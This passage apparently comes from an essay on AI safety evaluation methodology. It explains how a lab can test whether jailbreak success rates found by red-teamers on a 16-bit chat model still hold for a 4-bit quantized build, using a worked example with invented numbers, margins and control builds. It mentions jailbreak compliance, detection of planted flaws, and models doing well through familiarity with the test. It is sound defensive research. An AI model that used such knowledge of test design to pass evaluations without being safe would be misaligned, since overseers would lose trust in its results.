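| Method | Detection rates for flaws planted in the shipped model by several recipes, with the lowest rate used to interpret a clean result, and a false-alarm rate from copies without a planted flaw |

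When a harm is very rare, a lab cannot practically run enough prompts to support a claim about its rate. Kaur calculates that 138 prompts without harm are enough to halve the odds that the rate is 1 percent rather than 0.5 percent, and 458 cut those odds to a tenth. But if the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000 and the lower is again half that, even 100,000 prompts without harm cannot halve the odds. For a harm that rare and serious, a lab would do better to show that the model lacks the ability to cause it.

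### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A lab has tested a chat model at 16 bits and plans to ship a 4-bit build. Outside experts spent three weeks attacking the 16-bit model and made 2,000 attempts, none of which rewords another. The lab wants to claim that the attack success rate the experts found also holds for the 4-bit build.

This is a rate claim. Earlier tests suggest that the original will comply with about 6 percent of the attempts. The lab would make the same release decision at 8 percent, so it sets a margin of 2 points. It sets a stricter margin of 1 point for the 400 attempts that concern biology. A pilot on other prompts suggests churn of about 5 percent and a true shift of perhaps half a point. With those values, the lab needs about 1,370 prompts for an 80 percent chance of showing equivalence, so 2,000 should be enough for the overall comparison.

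The lab replays all the attempts on both models.

| | 4-bit build complied | 4-bit build did not comply |
|---|---|---|
| **Original complied** | 80 | 40 |
| **Original did not comply** | 52 | 1,828 |

The original complied with 120 attempts, or 6.0 percent, and the 4-bit build with 132, or 6.6 percent. The lab also runs an 8-bit null build and a control that it adjusted to comply about 3 percentage points more often than the original.

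| Compared with the original | Newly complied | No longer complied | Churn | Shift (points) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit null build | 29 | 31 | 3.0% | −0.1 | −0.7 to +0.5 |
| 4-bit build | 52 | 40 | 4.6% | +0.6 | −0.2 to +1.4 |
| Control known to differ | 90 | 28 | 5.9% | +3.1 | +2.2 to +4.0 |

The interval for the 4-bit build lies between −2 and +2, so the two models are equivalent by the standard the lab set. The control falls outside the margin, which shows that the test could have detected a shift of 3 points. The null build suggests that about two thirds of the 4-bit build's churn is background. The experts then spend two days trying new attacks on the 4-bit build and find no new kind of failure. The lab applies their overall finding to the product and publishes 6.6 percent as the build's own rate on the replayed attacks.

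The biology attempts lead to a different decision. The 4-bit build newly complied with four of them and stopped complying with three, a shift of +0.25 points. The interval runs from about −0.8 to +1.3, which crosses the 1-point margin, and it is rough because the builds disagreed on only seven attempts. The result is therefore undetermined. Even if the true shift were zero, the lab would need about 1,500 biology prompts to settle it. It has only 400, so it asks the experts to repeat the biology part of their work on the 4-bit build.

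Now suppose that, in the overall comparison, the 4-bit build had newly complied with 70 attempts and stopped complying with 34. The shift would be +1.8 points, still below the 2-point margin, but the interval would run from +1.0 to +2.6. The lab could not claim equivalence, because the data would be compatible with a rise above the margin. The data would also show a real increase, since the interval excludes zero.

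Running more prompts would be a poor response, because if the true shift were 1.8 points, the lab would need about 80,000 prompts for an 80 percent chance of showing that the shift was below 2 points. The lab could instead ship the 8-bit build, whose interval lies well within the margin, or ask the experts to test the 4-bit build in full. It could also try another 4-bit method, but it should use fresh prompts, because a lab that keeps trying methods on the same prompts will eventually find one that passes by luck.

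### Cost and delay

The comparison in the example takes 8,000 replies, 2,000 from each of four models, and some human labelling. This takes little effort compared with three weeks of expert work. The EU Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations of serious risks, so reusing one saves a lab about a month.

Late changes are harder to accommodate because each repair made after testing requires another comparison. A lab can prepare by keeping the prompts, the control and the labelling instructions ready. A change in the last days may still delay the release, and the lab should accept that delay if the model has dangerous capabilities.

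The protocol is also demanding for the volunteers and small companies that make many of the 4-bit copies. They can't hire experts, and they may not have the original developer's prompts. The developer is better placed to do this work, and could test and publish one recommended build in each popular format to give users an alternative to an untested copy.

### Why use a stand-in at all

A lab that has the shipped model ready for a paired comparison should test that model directly whenever the test is easy to run. The paired comparison is for tests that are impractical to repeat, such as an expert search for attacks. Experts can discover an attack that is on nobody's list, and replaying it on the shipped model takes seconds. The replay isn't a substitute for their search, but it can show whether what they learned about the model they studied still applies.

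For some questions, such as setting a ceiling or measuring how often a detector finds flaws, the shipped model is the wrong one to test, even if the lab can afford to test it. A lab also has to start looking for problems before the final weights are ready, so that it has time to fix them. In these cases the protocol limits what the lab may conclude from the stand-in.

The objection does apply to a lab that uses a stand-in out of habit. If an automated refusal test takes an hour and the lab has run it only on the 16-bit original, the lab should run it on the build it ships, which makes a paired comparison unnecessary.

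### Passing on one set of prompts

Two models can behave alike on 2,000 prompts and differently on the next 2,000. Similarly, Kaya's 4-bit Llama build matched the original in one jailbreak test but not in another.

Kaur lists three requirements for inferring deployed behaviour from a test. The sample must be large enough, the prompts must represent real use, and good results must reflect a lasting property of the model rather than familiarity with the test. A narrow interval addresses only the first requirement. A lab can make the prompts more representative by drawing some from recent conversations, as OpenAI did when it simulated deployment. The lab can guard against familiarity by withholding a set of prompts from the people who choose the compression method or train the final snapshot.

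These measures reduce the problem without removing it, so the published claim should be no broader than the test. The worked example could support the claim "The 4-bit build is equivalent to the original within 2 points on these kinds of single-message attack in English", but not "The 4-bit build is as safe as the original". After release, the lab can run the same grader on real conversations and compare the results with what it expected from the paired test. If they don't match, the lab should stop applying the stand-in's result until it knows why.
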